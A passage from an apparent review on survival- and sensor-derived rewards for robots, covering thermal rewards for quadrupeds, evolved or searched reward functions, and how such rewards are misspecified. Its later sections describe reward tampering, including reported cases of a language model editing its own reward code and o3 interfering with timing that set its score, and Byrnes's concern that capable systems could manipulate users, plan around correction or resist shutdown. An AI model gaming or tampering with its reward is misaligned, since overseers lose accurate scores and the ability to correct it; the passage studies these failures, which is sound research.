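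Their solution is to penalise the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. Those 10 watts raise this final temperature by about 20 degrees, and the prediction changes within a single stride. The prediction comes from a model of how heat flows through a Unitree Go2, a newer four-legged robot, which they fitted to two recordings of more than four hours each. On 21 other recordings, some from a second Go2, the model's average error was below 1 °C.

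The twelve predictions still have to become one number. WAMOEBA-2 took the worst score, and Ségas and colleagues use a softened version of the same idea. They rescale each temperature so that 40 °C or less counts as 0 and 80 °C as 1, and then compute

penalty = (average of x²⁰)^(1/20)

where x is the rescaled temperature. Suppose one gait would heat a single motor to 76 °C and leave the other eleven below 40 °C, while another would heat all twelve to 60 °C. A plain average gives the first gait 0.08 and the second 0.50, so it favours the gait that almost burns out a motor. The formula gives them 0.79 and 0.50. Unlike a strict maximum, it also gives the learner some credit for cooling the second-hottest motor.

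Carrying a 5 kg load at 1 metre per second, the real robot overheated after 19 minutes with the ordinary policy. With the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes, until its battery ran out. Its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown temperature, although the room was 4 °C warmer than in the ordinary policy's test. The new gait used 142 watts, compared with 244 for the ordinary one. At 244 watts the battery would have lasted about 100 minutes, so overheating prevented the robot from covering most of the distance its battery allowed with the ordinary policy. On a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, the robot carried no load and completed 47 laps with the new policy, compared with 25 with the ordinary one.

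A simpler reward might have achieved much of this. In simulation with the 5 kg load, the ordinary policy's hottest motor was heading for 131 °C. Adding a penalty on squared torque, which needs no model of heat, brought this down to 80 °C, and the thermal reward brought it down to 72 °C. Ségas and colleagues report no endurance run with the torque penalty on the real robot, so the 174 minutes don't show how much the thermal model contributed. According to the review *AI-driven quadruped robots*, penalties on torque, power and battery drain are already common in this field, but large ones can slow the gait or make the robot less robust. The thermal policy also lost some performance, following speed commands on stairs 18 to 19% less accurately than the ordinary one.

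Neither quadruped's reward was fully sensor-derived, because most of its terms concern walking. Both rewards are closer to Candia-Rivera's proposal of a task reward minus a weighted penalty for the state of the body. The Go2's policy also receives no temperatures, so if someone draped a blanket over the robot, it would keep walking the same way until it shut down. The A1's policy would detect that its motors were getting hot.

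### Time, noise and damage

A robot can learn much faster from an invented body than from a real one. If the Koala robot's temperature formula applies at every control step, the robot loses half its heat within a second of stopping. The Go2's motors take tens of minutes to warm up or cool down, so a robot that had to discover by trial and error that resting cools its motors would get only a few tries a day.

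Real trials are also scarce. The 210 Koala runs lasted about ten minutes each, for a total of at most 36 hours. With 8,192 simulated robots, Qian and colleagues collected more than two hours of experience in every simulated second. Yoshida and colleagues' foraging animal needed 87 simulated days, and even that would be hard to match on a real robot.

Real sensors measure a robot's body incompletely. The Go2's temperature readings lag about 12 seconds behind the motors, and the robot estimates torque from current instead of measuring it. When Ségas and colleagues fitted their model to the temperatures alone, it estimated the robot's idle power at 18 watts, while electrical measurements showed 44. They had to measure the power separately before the model's parameters made physical sense. A reward computed from a thermometer would have similar errors, and a robot that learned from it would have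 no second instrument to check them against.

Overheating could also damage a real robot, so manufacturers build in a shutdown before the motor fails. The robots in these tests were therefore learning or acting to avoid a shutdown, after which someone could let them cool and start again. Robots often carry sensors for wear and damage too. AlphaGalileo describes a further step, in which such readings influence learning instead of just triggering a fixed response.

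Very little of the evidence for survival-based reward therefore comes from hardware. A full demonstration would need a physical robot that measures several of its own essential variables, computes its reward from them and learns from that reward outside simulation. The Cyber Rodents came close, but they had only one need. WAMOEBA-2 had the sensors but no reward, the Koala robot's needs were simulated, and the two quadrupeds learned entirely in simulation.

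In 2024 Yoshida, Hoshinori Kanazawa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi released a preprint on using reinforcement learning for homeostasis to produce integrated robot behaviour. A review by Yoshida and colleagues cites it as showing that homeostatic reinforcement learning is robust and can operate in real-world systems, and Horibe and Yoshida list it among reports of goal-directed behaviour that emerged from such training. Yoshida is an author of all three papers. Neither of the citing papers specifies which variables the robot regulated, how long it kept going or how much it learned outside a simulator. The citations support the claim that the method has run on a real robot, but they do not show how well it keeps a robot working.

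## Experiments in which the reward itself is evolved or tuned

In every experiment so far that used set points, a person chose them. Theorists usually credit evolution with setting them in animals. Gros (2009), in *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems*, defines the survival instinct as the task of keeping certain variables in a "genetically given range", and gives blood sugar and a robot's battery status as examples. An action gets a positive reward if it moves the variables closer to their targets, much as in drive reduction. But a robot has no genes, so someone has to supply the range. One option is to imitate evolution by trying many reward functions and keeping those whose robots last longest.

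### A search wrapped around a learner

Tuning a reward takes two loops. In the inner loop, a robot learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from a fixed reward function. The outer loop changes the reward function between lifetimes. Suppose a designer doesn't know whether the office robot's set point for charge should be 60%, 80% or 95%. A program trains a simulated robot from scratch with each value, in many office layouts, and records how many days each robot keeps running. It then tries new values close to the best one. The robot's reward still comes only from the changes in drive that its set point produces, not from the number of days it runs.

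Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. They start with a particular learner, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that scores a whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is

r* = the candidate r with the highest average F(h)

where h is the history of one lifetime spent learning from r, and the average is over environments and over chance events within them. F could count days survived, offspring or meals. The definition doesn't specify how to search, and Singh and colleagues used no mutation or inheritance. They simply tried every candidate on a coarse grid of values.

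If the candidates include a reward equal to the agent's fitness gains as they occur, the optimal reward by definition can't do worse than that one. The experiments are useful because they show how much better another reward can do, and why.

### Inherited evaluations

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with only natural selection as feedback. Each of their simulated organisms inherits two neural networks. One chooses actions, and the other evaluates the organism's situation to provide the reward that the first learns from. An organism that inherited an evaluation favouring predators, for example, would learn to approach them and would probably leave few descendants.

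Ackley and Littman compared this combination with evolution alone and learning alone, and found it more successful than either at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. They also ran one well-adapted population far past the original time limit to test its long-term stability.

Singh and colleagues describe what evolved there as a secondary reward. A primary reward scores an event such as eating, while a secondary reward scores a situation by what it usually leads to, as a Q-value does. The difference matters when the world changes. Organisms that inherit a liking for the north side of the arena because food used to grow there will keep going north after the food has moved, while those that inherit a liking for eating can learn the new location.

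Singh and colleagues chose the best reward by comparing the scores of all the candidates. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) instead leaves the selection to births and deaths in a two-dimensional physics simulation. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns from it while hunting for food. Whether the agent reproduces or dies depends on its age and internal energy, so the population can grow or shrink. The researchers expected this process to select rewards that contribute to population growth.

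A reward that keeps an agent alive may still discourage it from reproducing. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) let simulated agents decide when to mate, and rewarded them according to their energy. The agents lost interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. They solved the problem by adding a second reward that was always positive for mating. With both rewards, learning kept imperfect agents alive in cases where evolution alone led to extinction. An office robot has a similar problem if its owner scraps robots that deliver few parcels. If the robot were rewarded only for battery charge, it would learn to stay in its dock, and the owner would scrap it for delivering too few parcels.

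### Thirst without fitness

In the first experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid of four connected rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. These corners stayed the same throughout a lifetime but changed between lifetimes. Each meal satisfied the agent's hunger for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

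The agent used Q-learning for 75,000 steps and could sense its position, hunger and thirst. The candidate rewards depended only on hunger and thirst, and Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them. The best one had these values:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

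A hungry agent thus loses an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although thirst doesn't appear in the fitness function. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, agents drank often and ate too little. The 1.0 in the third row looks like a mistake, since it rewards a fed agent more for being thirsty. It probably does little harm, because the agent can't eat while thirsty, so it has no way to seek out that state.

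Even without a reward for drinking, Q-learning can in principle discover that water leads to food, but this takes time. With the thirst penalty, drinking improves the reward immediately. The proofs about drive concern the best possible policy, which a learner with a limited lifetime may never reach.

A reward of zero for hunger and a positive number for eating did very badly, while the best fitness-based reward gave hunger a nonzero value. Subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes how the agent explores. The agent's estimates of each action's value start near zero. If each hungry step earns a reward of −0.05, the actions it has tried soon fall below zero and the untried ones look better. A reward of zero for hunger gives the agent no such push to try something new. Singh and colleagues think this probably explains the result.

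### Play before there is any food

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a fuller study by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, replaced the food and water with two boxes. While food was available, a closed box always contained some. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it during that step. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one condition, food was available for the agent's whole lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the lifetime was 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

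The search covered 54,000 reward functions, and the two conditions had different winners:

| State of the agent and boxes | Food throughout | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
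| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both rewards favour opening a box, even when it is empty. In the second condition, food appeared only at step 10,000. By then the agent had learned where the boxes were and how to open them, so it could eat immediately. An agent with the best fitness-based reward could only then start learning that boxes contain food. Gros similarly argues that maximising the chance of survival is a poor use of resources when survival isn't at stake, and that curiosity may then do more for an animal's lifetime fitness.

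The winning rewards also made agents go back and forth between the boxes. An open box took ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box took fewer, so this yielded more food than waiting beside one box. Agents with some of the losing rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

### One worm in ten thousand steps

The largest difference came from a third experiment, in which a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. After the bird ate a worm, another appeared at one of the other two ends. The bird could detect a worm only when they were in the same square. It planned its moves with a model learned from experience, but the model based its predictions only on the current observation, so the bird couldn't take into account that it had just checked a corridor and found it empty.

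Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The candidate rewards combined a payment for eating with one for doing something the bird hadn't done recently:

r = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. An action it last took two steps ago earns half of b, and one it last took twenty steps ago earns 95% of b. The averages over 200 sampled environments were:

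| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird whose reward was exactly what its designers wanted to maximise did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model wrongly predicted food where it had eaten before, so it got stuck. The best reward kept the bird moving through all three corridors, although it didn't correct the model. It still had to include some reward for eating, because otherwise the bird would have had no reason to eat a worm it found.

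A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would probably need much less of this. Singh and colleagues say that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for the agent's limitations. They say a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for an agent with a suitable learning method, a full view of its state and enough time in a stable world. The best reward depends on the learner as well as the environment, so an engineer who evolves a reward with one learning algorithm and later installs a better one may have to repeat the search.

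Testing 54,000 rewards in 200 environments for 10,000 steps takes 108 billion steps, and Singh and colleagues also tried several learning settings for each reward. At one step per second, a single physical robot would need more than 3,400 years to complete them. More selective searches can reduce the number of trials. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) describes an algorithm that evolves reward functions written as small programs, and reports that agents learned better from some of them than from the task's natural reward.

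### What the Cyber Rodents inherited

The Cyber Rodents could copy their "genes" to one another by infrared light, which let them reproduce in software. According to Doya, the genes in the battery-catching experiment encoded learning settings, such as how widely a robot explored. A robot's catches counted towards its score only after an initial learning period, and the program combined and mutated the best genes for the next generation. The reward for catching a pack stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tuned only how the robots learned.

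In related work, Stefan Elfwing and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve shaping rewards along with other learning settings. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping is equivalent to starting the agent's Q-values at nonzero values, and that its influence fades as the agent learns. A shaping bonus for opening boxes might have faded before the food arrived. Shaping couldn't have freed the bird either, because it doesn't change which policy is best under the bird's faulty model.

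Uchibe and Doya evolved intrinsic rewards for a learner to maximise, while treating the designer's extrinsic rewards as constraints. Their learning method was meant to ensure that the final policy didn't depart from the one the extrinsic rewards implied. In both lines of work, evolution can help a robot learn, but a designer still decided that catching batteries is good.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) argues that constraints can also express something that a single reward can't. Suppose a fast route lets the office robot deliver 10 parcels an hour with a 20% risk of overheating, and a slow route lets it deliver 4 with no risk. If its owner accepts an average risk of 10%, the best plan is to take each route half the time, which delivers 7 parcels an hour. If the limit is replaced with a reward of parcels minus λ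 times the risk, the robot always prefers the fast route when λ is below 30 and the slow one when λ is above 30. At exactly 30 it is indifferent, so no value of λ makes the mixture better than both routes.

Hamidi and Deacon apply this to homeostasis because essential variables have lethal limits, and an organism must stay within them but gains nothing by staying further inside. They accept that a fixed drive function can combine several needs into one number. Their argument works best for limits on an average, such as wear over a year. If a motor melts at 90 °C, however, the cool hours beforehand don't help, and a large enough penalty for reaching 90 °C can express the limit.

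### Priorities that change during a lifetime

Evolution adjusts a reward only between lifetimes, which is slow for an owner with one robot. Konidaris and Barto's 2006 motivational system makes some of the adjustment while the robot is running. It represents the robot's needs as separate drives on a comparable scale and changes their priorities with experience, so it adjusts weights that the drive formula leaves to the designer. For example, a robot in a building with unreliable chargers could come to treat a low battery as more urgent than the same model would in a building with a charger on every floor.

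The Koala robot's changing hormone sensitivity had a similar purpose, but Konidaris and Barto's drives produce rewards that a reinforcement learner can use. As with habituation, though, the robot's earlier value estimates go out of date when a priority changes. A designer also still has to write the rule that turns experience into priorities.

Some neuroscientists have proposed that patterns of activity in a brain copy themselves, vary and compete, so that a form of natural selection takes place within one lifetime. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that some of these patterns could represent reward functions. If so, the outer search for a reward function could run inside a single animal. This is a hypothesis about brains, and Hamidi and Deacon haven't built a robot that works this way.

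### A proxy for the worlds it came from

With any of these methods, the outer search favours rewards that led to high fitness in the environments it used. Singh and colleagues note that even sex only predicts evolutionary success. Such a proxy can depend closely on the conditions under which it was selected. In the two box experiments, the rules for opening a box and eating were identical, but a change in when food was available turned the reward for opening a box from positive to slightly negative.

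Suppose a designer evolves rewards for the office robot in simulated buildings where the charger always stands beside a radiator. Evolution might select a reward for warmth, because it guides a new robot to the charger sooner than a reward for charge does. In a building where the charger and radiator are far apart, this robot would seek warmth, just like the robot that had learned to do so from a correct reward. More learning wouldn't help this one, though, because it would keep earning a high reward beside the radiator while its battery ran down.

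A designer can make this less likely by moving the radiators around during the search. Singh and colleagues did something similar by letting the boxes be in any two corners of their grids, so a reward for standing in one particular corner would have been useless on average. Their candidate rewards also ignored location. The search can only remove coincidences that vary, either because the designer thought to vary them or by chance.

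### Does an account of goals need an account of evolution?

Hamidi and Deacon argue that homeostatic theories leave open the most basic question, which is where goals come from. Standard reinforcement learning takes the reward as given, and homeostatic theory derives the reward from set points that it attributes to evolution. They conclude that if the reward defines the goal, a formal account of goals requires a formal account of the evolutionary process that produced them. They don't think curiosity solves this problem, because a curiosity bonus just replaces one human-designed objective with another.

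Hamidi and Deacon then apply the argument to evolution. Natural selection needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain where the first ones came from. As a possible starting point, they propose a chemical system in which one process produces catalysts and another assembles a container around them. Either process alone would use up the conditions it depends on, but together each maintains what the other needs. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting without anyone having set it a goal. They admit that they haven't shown how a process like this would start evolution in a brain.

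The optimal reward framework suggests that we can explain why a reward is good without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues explain why a penalty for thirst is a good reward by pointing to the fitness function, the environments and the limits of the learner. Their candidate rewards did not descend from earlier ones, and the explanation would be the same if someone had guessed the numbers. To know whether a set point of 80% suits an office robot, an engineer likewise needs to test how robots with that set point fare, but doesn't need to know how it was chosen.

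The reply works once there is a standard for judging rewards, but it leaves open where that standard comes from. Hamidi and Deacon have a point here, since Singh and colleagues decided that meals would count as fitness. This is a gap in a theory of living things, but in robotics the owner should set the standard, and has to state it carefully. If the outer search scores robots only on how many days they keep running, it will favour delivering parcels only where deliveries happen to keep a robot running longer.

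## How a survival reward can be wrongly specified

Rewards computed from sensors are meant to save design work. Sakamoto and Kurashige say their method spares designers from rewriting the reward whenever the environment or the task changes. Yoshida warns that a badly hand-crafted reward may cause serious problems in an agent that learns for days or months, and proposes the log of the survival probability as the reward instead. Yoshida and colleagues rely on the body and its surroundings, rather than the reward, for complexity. But all of them still had to choose numbers, and a poor choice can produce a robot that wears itself out, does no work or gets its best score by breaking down.

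### What the designer still chooses

The formula for Yoshida's agent on nine squares contains three such numbers. One of them, a width of 1,000, sets how fast the chance of survival falls on either side of the best battery level. At a battery level of 40, the agent loses 0.4 reward per step. With a width of 100, it would lose 4 per step, as if it had a 98% chance of dying at each step. With a width of 10,000, it would lose 0.04, as if that chance were 4%. The derivation of the reward is equally valid for all three widths.

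The Muroran group's rules have no set points, but they still depend on the designer's knowledge of danger through the choice of sensor range. Sakamoto and Kurashige use the highest possible reading as the standard for strong inputs, assuming that someone has fitted a sensor whose range suits the threats to the robot. With Ono and colleagues' constants, a reading of 90 °C on a thermometer that goes up to 100 °C scores 0.008 for strength, which signals extreme danger. If an engineer replaces it with a thermometer that goes up to 200 °C, the same temperature scores 0.73 and counts as safe.

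A designer who wanted the office robot to keep itself in good condition would have to settle at least the following:

| Choice | A possible setting | What a poor choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which readings count | Charge and casing temperature | Wear on the wheels costs nothing |
| Set points | 80% charge, 30 °C | At 100% charge, the robot keeps going back to top up |
| Tolerances | Warning at 10% charge | The warning comes too late to reach a distant charger |
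| Shape of the drive | Squared distance | Small shortages hardly count |
| Weights between needs | 1% of charge equals 1 °C | The robot stays cool and lets its battery run flat |
| Adaptation rate | A thousandth of the gap per input | The robot gets used to dangerous heat |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | If it is too low, the robot never sets out for the charger |
| Task against survival | 10 points per parcel | The robot stays at its dock or burns out a motor |

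The choices in a survival reward, such as how much weight to give motor temperature, concern the robot's body, so the designer can keep them when the robot moves from carrying parcels to patrolling corridors. This could save a lot of work for a robot with twenty jobs. But a mistake in that weight affects all twenty jobs, whereas a mistake in a parcel reward affects only parcel deliveries.

### Damage without a sensor

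A sensor-derived reward is the same for any two conditions of the body that produce the same readings, so a robot that maximizes this reward will accept any amount of unmeasured damage for a small measured gain. For example, the office robot might reach the lift by going around a raised cable cover or straight over it. Going over it saves a little charge but jolts the wheel bearings. If the bearings have no sensor, the robot will go over the cover every time, and the wear won't lower its reward until a wheel seizes.

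A broken sensor has a similar effect. If the battery gauge sticks at 80%, the robot's drive for charge stays at zero while the battery drains, and it has no reason to return to the dock. The Muroran group's later rule, which treats an unchanging reading as a danger, would detect this fault, but it would also penalise a healthy robot whose charge holds steady at the dock.

Designers can address this by adding sensors, though each one needs its own limits and its own weight in the reward. They can also estimate hidden damage from what the robot has done, for instance by deducting a little reward for each trip over the cable cover. The torque penalty for the simulated animals that ate red and blue food was a correction of this kind.

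Such estimates are limited because an agent's beliefs about the world can contain no more information than its record of past actions and observations, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains. If that record contains no information about how worn the bearings are, a reward computed from it can't penalise the wear, and someone has to take the wheel off to check.

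### A safe robot that does no work

In 1962 the psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot, the fungus-eater, that mined uranium on a distant planet and gathered wild fungi for fuel. Yoshida cites Toda's work as an early discussion of survival in artificial agents. If the robot's reward covered only its survival needs, it would have no incentive to do its job of mining uranium.

If the office robot learns from Yoshida's reward with the best charge set to 80%, it gets the highest possible reward, zero, while it sits on the dock at 80%. Every delivery uses charge and lowers its total reward. Sakamoto and Kurashige's robot, which learned to spend more time in a safe corner, would be just as little use for deliveries.

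The designer can add a reward for each parcel but then has to choose its size. If a delivery takes 100 steps, the survival part of the reward subtracts about 10 points for a trip at around 70% charge (100 × 10²/1000) and about 100 points for a trip at around 48%. A robot that considers only the next trip will therefore stop to recharge at about 70% if a parcel earns 10 points, and at about 48% if it earns 100. The parcel reward thus affects how low the battery runs, even if the designer meant it only as the value of a parcel.

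A parcel reward also brings back the original problem with hand-set rewards, because someone must replace it when the robot moves to a different job, such as night patrol. Only the survival part of the reward carries over.

An owner could instead build the task into the robot's surroundings by having the dock supply power only in exchange for delivered parcels. The reward would then depend only on charge. Yoshida mentions a related idea in McFarland and Bösser, who compared natural selection with a market economy when they set out what a self-sufficient robot needs. The owner still has to decide how much charge the dock supplies per parcel. If one parcel brings a full charge, the robot delivers one and then rests until it runs low. If a parcel brings less charge than the delivery uses, the robot does better to stay where it is.

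### When dying early scores better

As with the simulated agent that couldn't find food, a reward made up only of penalties can favour an early death. Suppose the office robot learns from Yoshida's original reward with a discount factor of 0.95, its charger has failed, and it is idling at 40% charge with almost no drain, at a cost of 0.4 per step. If it waits indefinitely, its discounted loss is

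0.4 + 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.95² × 0.4 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.95) = 8

If the robot drives down the stairs and breaks, it loses 0.4 for that step and nothing afterwards, so driving down the stairs is the policy with the higher reward.

Yoshida's own agent nevertheless learned to stay alive, with the same discount factor and with runs that ended at death, probably because his simulator killed the agent with exactly the probabilities in the reward formula. At a battery level of 40, the agent had a one-in-three chance of dying at each step, so if it stayed there it could expect a loss of only about 0.4 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.67) = 1.1, not 8. Eating poison would have ended the run sooner, but the reward penalizes the added risk, so eating it once and then staying at 40 would raise the expected loss to about 1.4. The office robot's formula, by contrast, doesn't match its actual risks. The robot can idle safely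 at 40%, which the formula treats as very dangerous, and it can die on the stairs, which the formula leaves out.

Designers can remove the incentive in several ways. In the table below, "drive" means the size of Yoshida's penalty, which is 0.4 at a battery level of 40 and 3.6 at zero.

| Reward | Waiting at 40% | Driving down the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.4 per step | −8 | −0.4 |
| The same, plus a death penalty of 10 | −8 | −10.4 |
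| The same, plus a bonus of 0.5 for each step survived | +2 | −0.4 |
| Fall in drive | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in drive, with death treated as an empty battery | 0 | −3.2 |

A penalty for dying works only if it is large enough, which here means more than 7.6. If an engineer later raises the discount factor to 0.99, waiting loses the robot 40 points instead of 8, and the penalty of 10 is no longer enough. A very large penalty causes a different problem. If dying takes away 1,000 points and delivering a parcel earns 10, the robot will refuse any delivery with more than a 1% chance of killing it.

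A survival bonus has to be larger than the penalty it offsets, but it can make a robot slow to finish its work. If each training run ends when a parcel arrives, a robot with no other penalties can collect a bonus of 0.5 per step by holding on to the parcel. With a discount factor of 0.95, holding it indefinitely is worth 10, the same as the reward for delivering it.

Rewarding the robot for reducing its drive means it no longer gains by dying to end a steady shortage. Waiting and dying are then equally good, because falling down the stairs doesn't change the battery level. But when the shortage is getting worse, dying early is again better. If the battery drains by 1 point per step from 40 to 0, the robot loses about 1.2 in discounted reward, which it can avoid by throwing itself down the stairs at once. The rule in the last row of the table fixes this too, by treating any death as an empty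 battery. Falling down the stairs then loses the robot 3.2 in reward, so it does better to keep going and look for another charger.

### Cooling the thermometer instead of the motor

In these three failures, the sensors work as intended, but the designer chose a poor rule for turning their readings into reward. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the sensor or with the computation that produces the reward. For example, a robot with a movable fan could point it at a hot motor or at the thermometer attached to the motor. The thermometer is smaller and cools faster, so pointing the fan at it raises the reward sooner and uses less charge.

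Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what can influence what. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it is able to and if doing so raises the reward it observes. In a diagram, this requires an unbroken chain of arrows from a decision, through the thing in question, to a reward. The robot with the fan has two such chains:

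fan on motor → motor temperature → thermometer reading → reward

fan on thermometer → relation between motor and reading → thermometer reading → reward

Both chains end at the reward, so the robot may have an instrumental goal of cooling the thermometer. The diagram can't prove that it does, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible, not how strong it is. Without the second chain, the diagram would rule out this goal no matter how capable the robot became.

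Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid where an agent can see only four squares and earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. Visiting a certain square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four positions with fakes and then looking at the goal area, without moving any real diamonds. The researchers also imagine a self-driving car that stops driving after it finds a bug in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to have arrived.

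They distinguish this from the ordinary gaming of a bad reward. A robot that circles its dock to recharge all day is exploiting the rule, but its gauge still shows the true charge. They also treat interference with the reward program as a separate problem. Their real example is a 1954 experiment in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre could press a lever to stimulate it, and became so addicted that they forgot to eat and sleep. Hunger and tiredness normally protect a rat, but they had no effect against a more direct source of reward.

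A robot has some reason not to tamper with the sensor that determines its reward if it also uses that sensor to choose its actions. If it froze its battery gauge at 80%, it could no longer detect when it needed to recharge, and it would lose the rewards that depend on staying charged. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations. The walking policy of the four-legged Go2 robot, for example, received no temperature readings, although its reward depended on them. That policy learned in simulation, but a robot that learned this way on real hardware would lose no useful information by tampering with its thermometers.

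Everitt and colleagues consider several remedies. One protects the reward program by having the agent score every possible future with its current program. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the program to award 100 points per step, because the current program gives a low score to a future with a flat battery. This doesn't protect the thermometer, since the current program would still give a high score to a false reading.

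To guard against false readings, a designer can make the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The reward function could then withhold reward if the office robot's log recorded that it had turned its fan towards the thermometer. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward of this kind exists whenever some fixed policy does the task reliably. However, their proof uses a reward given only for following that policy, so in practice the designer might as well program the policy directly. A useful version would have to recognise good results from any policy, and false readings however the robot caused them.

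A reward can also depend on the agent's beliefs instead of its latest readings. A robot that has just blown cold air over its thermometer may still estimate that the motor is at 90 °C, and the reward would use that estimate. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. If 0.9 means "hot" and 0.1 means "cool", and an update to the agent's model swaps the two meanings, the same reward function will favour overheating. The robot also needs observations that sometimes reveal the real state. In the grid, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view, so a good model has to keep track of the real ones. An overheated motor shuts down whatever its thermometer shows, so tracking the real temperature would similarly help a model learn to predict shutdowns.

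Everitt and colleagues thought most learning agents of the time weren't capable of serious tampering. Later evidence of tampering comes mainly from language models. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained one on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery and other simple ways of gaming a score. They then gave it a task in which it could edit a copy of the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model trained only to be helpful never did in 100,000. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that when OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, it sometimes interfered with the timing that determined its score.

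These models were trained on a lot of text about scoring code, whereas a newly trained robot has no information about thermometers. But a robot can tamper with a sensor without understanding it. If the office robot happens to park under an air vent that cools its casing thermometer but not its motors, ordinary Q-learning will raise the estimated value of parking there, and the robot will return. The earlier experiments with simulated robots are weak evidence against this problem, because a simulator usually reads an internal variable directly, with no physical sensor to interfere with.

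### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems which learn from human writing and human ratings can't go far beyond what people already know. They argue that a rater who judges an action before seeing its consequences will reject a good idea that looks wrong. They want future systems to learn over long periods from "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the environment such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's resting heart rate. They also list hunger, pain and energy consumption as possible signals, so a robot's survival reward would be a special case of a grounded reward.

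They accept that users couldn't steer a system that maximised one signal towards whatever they wanted, so they suggest a reward function with two levels. A neural network observes the system's interactions with its user and the world, and combines measured signals into a reward that suits the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, so a small amount of human feedback can guide a lot of learning. In the office, the tenants' complaints could adjust how much the robot's reward depends on parcels, charge and noise.

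Silver and Sutton argue that this could make AI safer in some ways. A system that keeps learning can adapt when its hardware fails or when people show distress at what it is doing. Its owners can correct a bad reward step by step, for example by changing the reward of a paperclip-making system long before it uses up the Earth's resources. They also expect the time that real experiments take to limit how fast such systems improve. They concede that long periods of independent action leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

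Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learners that plan ahead, replied in April 2025 that Silver and Sutton's proposal leaves the main problem unsolved. A highly capable system rewarded for someone's heart rate and step count could score well by forcing that person to exercise. Adding a penalty for signs of distress would give the system a reason to suppress those signs. In his view the upper level doesn't help, because it can only choose among combinations of measured signals, and he expects every such combination to reward dangerous behaviour in a capable enough system. Rewarding only short-term results might prevent the worst schemes, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

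Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today and will keep working for some time. For example, a designer who sees a robot circling its dock can change the reward and retrain it. He expects this method to fail once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it, which raises the question of whether the system would resist shutdown. He also argues that people's experience of one another misleads them, because most humans have innate social drives that make them care about others and follow norms. A reward built from heart rates and exam results would not produce those drives. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists but says nobody knows how to write it.

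The best argument for Silver and Sutton's proposal is that their system has no fixed measure to maximise. They suggest that human feedback could be the overall goal, with the measured signals as a means to it. If the system's strategy upset its user, the user would give worse feedback and the reward would change. Byrnes's examples mostly concern particular signals, and they don't prove that every combination of signals is dangerous.

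Feedback is also a reading, however, and a system can tamper with it. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence their users' emotions to get more "likes", and Silver and Sutton include likes among their possible grounded signals. A reported satisfaction score indicates a user's welfare much as a thermometer reading indicates a motor's temperature. Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on the upper level distinguishing satisfied users from manipulated ones, but they don't explain how it would do so.

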